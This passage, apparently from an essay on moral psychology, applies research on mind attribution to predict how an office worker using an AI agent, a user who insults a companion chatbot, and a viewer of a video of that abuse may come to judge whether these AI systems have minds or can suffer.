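| An office worker who uses an AI agent all day | The worker and the companies involved | The worker saves time, and the companies make money | Usually not | None at present; a small drop if the worker comes to believe that the work hurts the agent |
| A user who insults a companion chatbot | The user | The user, who gets amusement or lets off steam | Perhaps afterwards, by the user | Uncertain: a rise if the user wants the insult to hurt, a drop if the user later makes excuses |
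| A viewer of a video of that abuse | Someone else | Not the viewer | Often | A small rise, mainly in the capacity for pain |

The office worker is by far the most common case, and the one most like meat eating. For now she feels no conflict, because she doesn't believe that the work distresses the agent. If a credible report claimed that long workloads distress AI agents, the slaughter experiments suggest that her rating of the agent's mind would fall a little. But she could instead tell herself that her employer requires her to use the agent, or avoid reading the report. The agent's autonomy might also raise her rating, because Pauketat and colleagues found that people perceived more mind in an AI system when it was described as autonomous, although describing it as sentient had a larger effect.

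The man who insults his companion chatbot is the hardest to predict. If he is angry because it seemed to betray him, he is like the people who imagined punishing an evil stranger, and he wants it to be able to feel the insults. If he is bored and curious how it will respond, he may not care whether it has a mind. He may later feel guilty and tell himself it was only a program. He is also more likely than most people to have believed beforehand that the chatbot was sentient. On the prior-mind account, this would make a drop in the mind he attributes to it more likely, but the evidence for such drops is weak and comes mainly from Sharon.

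The viewer is in nearly the same position as the people who read about George, so the prediction for her is the most secure. The predicted change is still small, like the one in George's pain rating. A video might have a larger effect than a written story because she can see the chatbot's replies, or a smaller one if she suspects that someone staged it for attention or assumes that the chatbot is imitating distress. If watching makes her feel helpless, she may turn against the victim, as Lerner and Simmons's students did.

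The viewer and the office worker will often be the same person. She may watch the video at lunch, feel sorry for the companion chatbot, and then go back to working with an agent that she has never thought of as having feelings. The chatbot was built to keep people company and the agent to do her accounts, and she would not like to give up the agent's help. Her view of the chatbot could change a little without affecting her view of the agent, even if both run on the same model.
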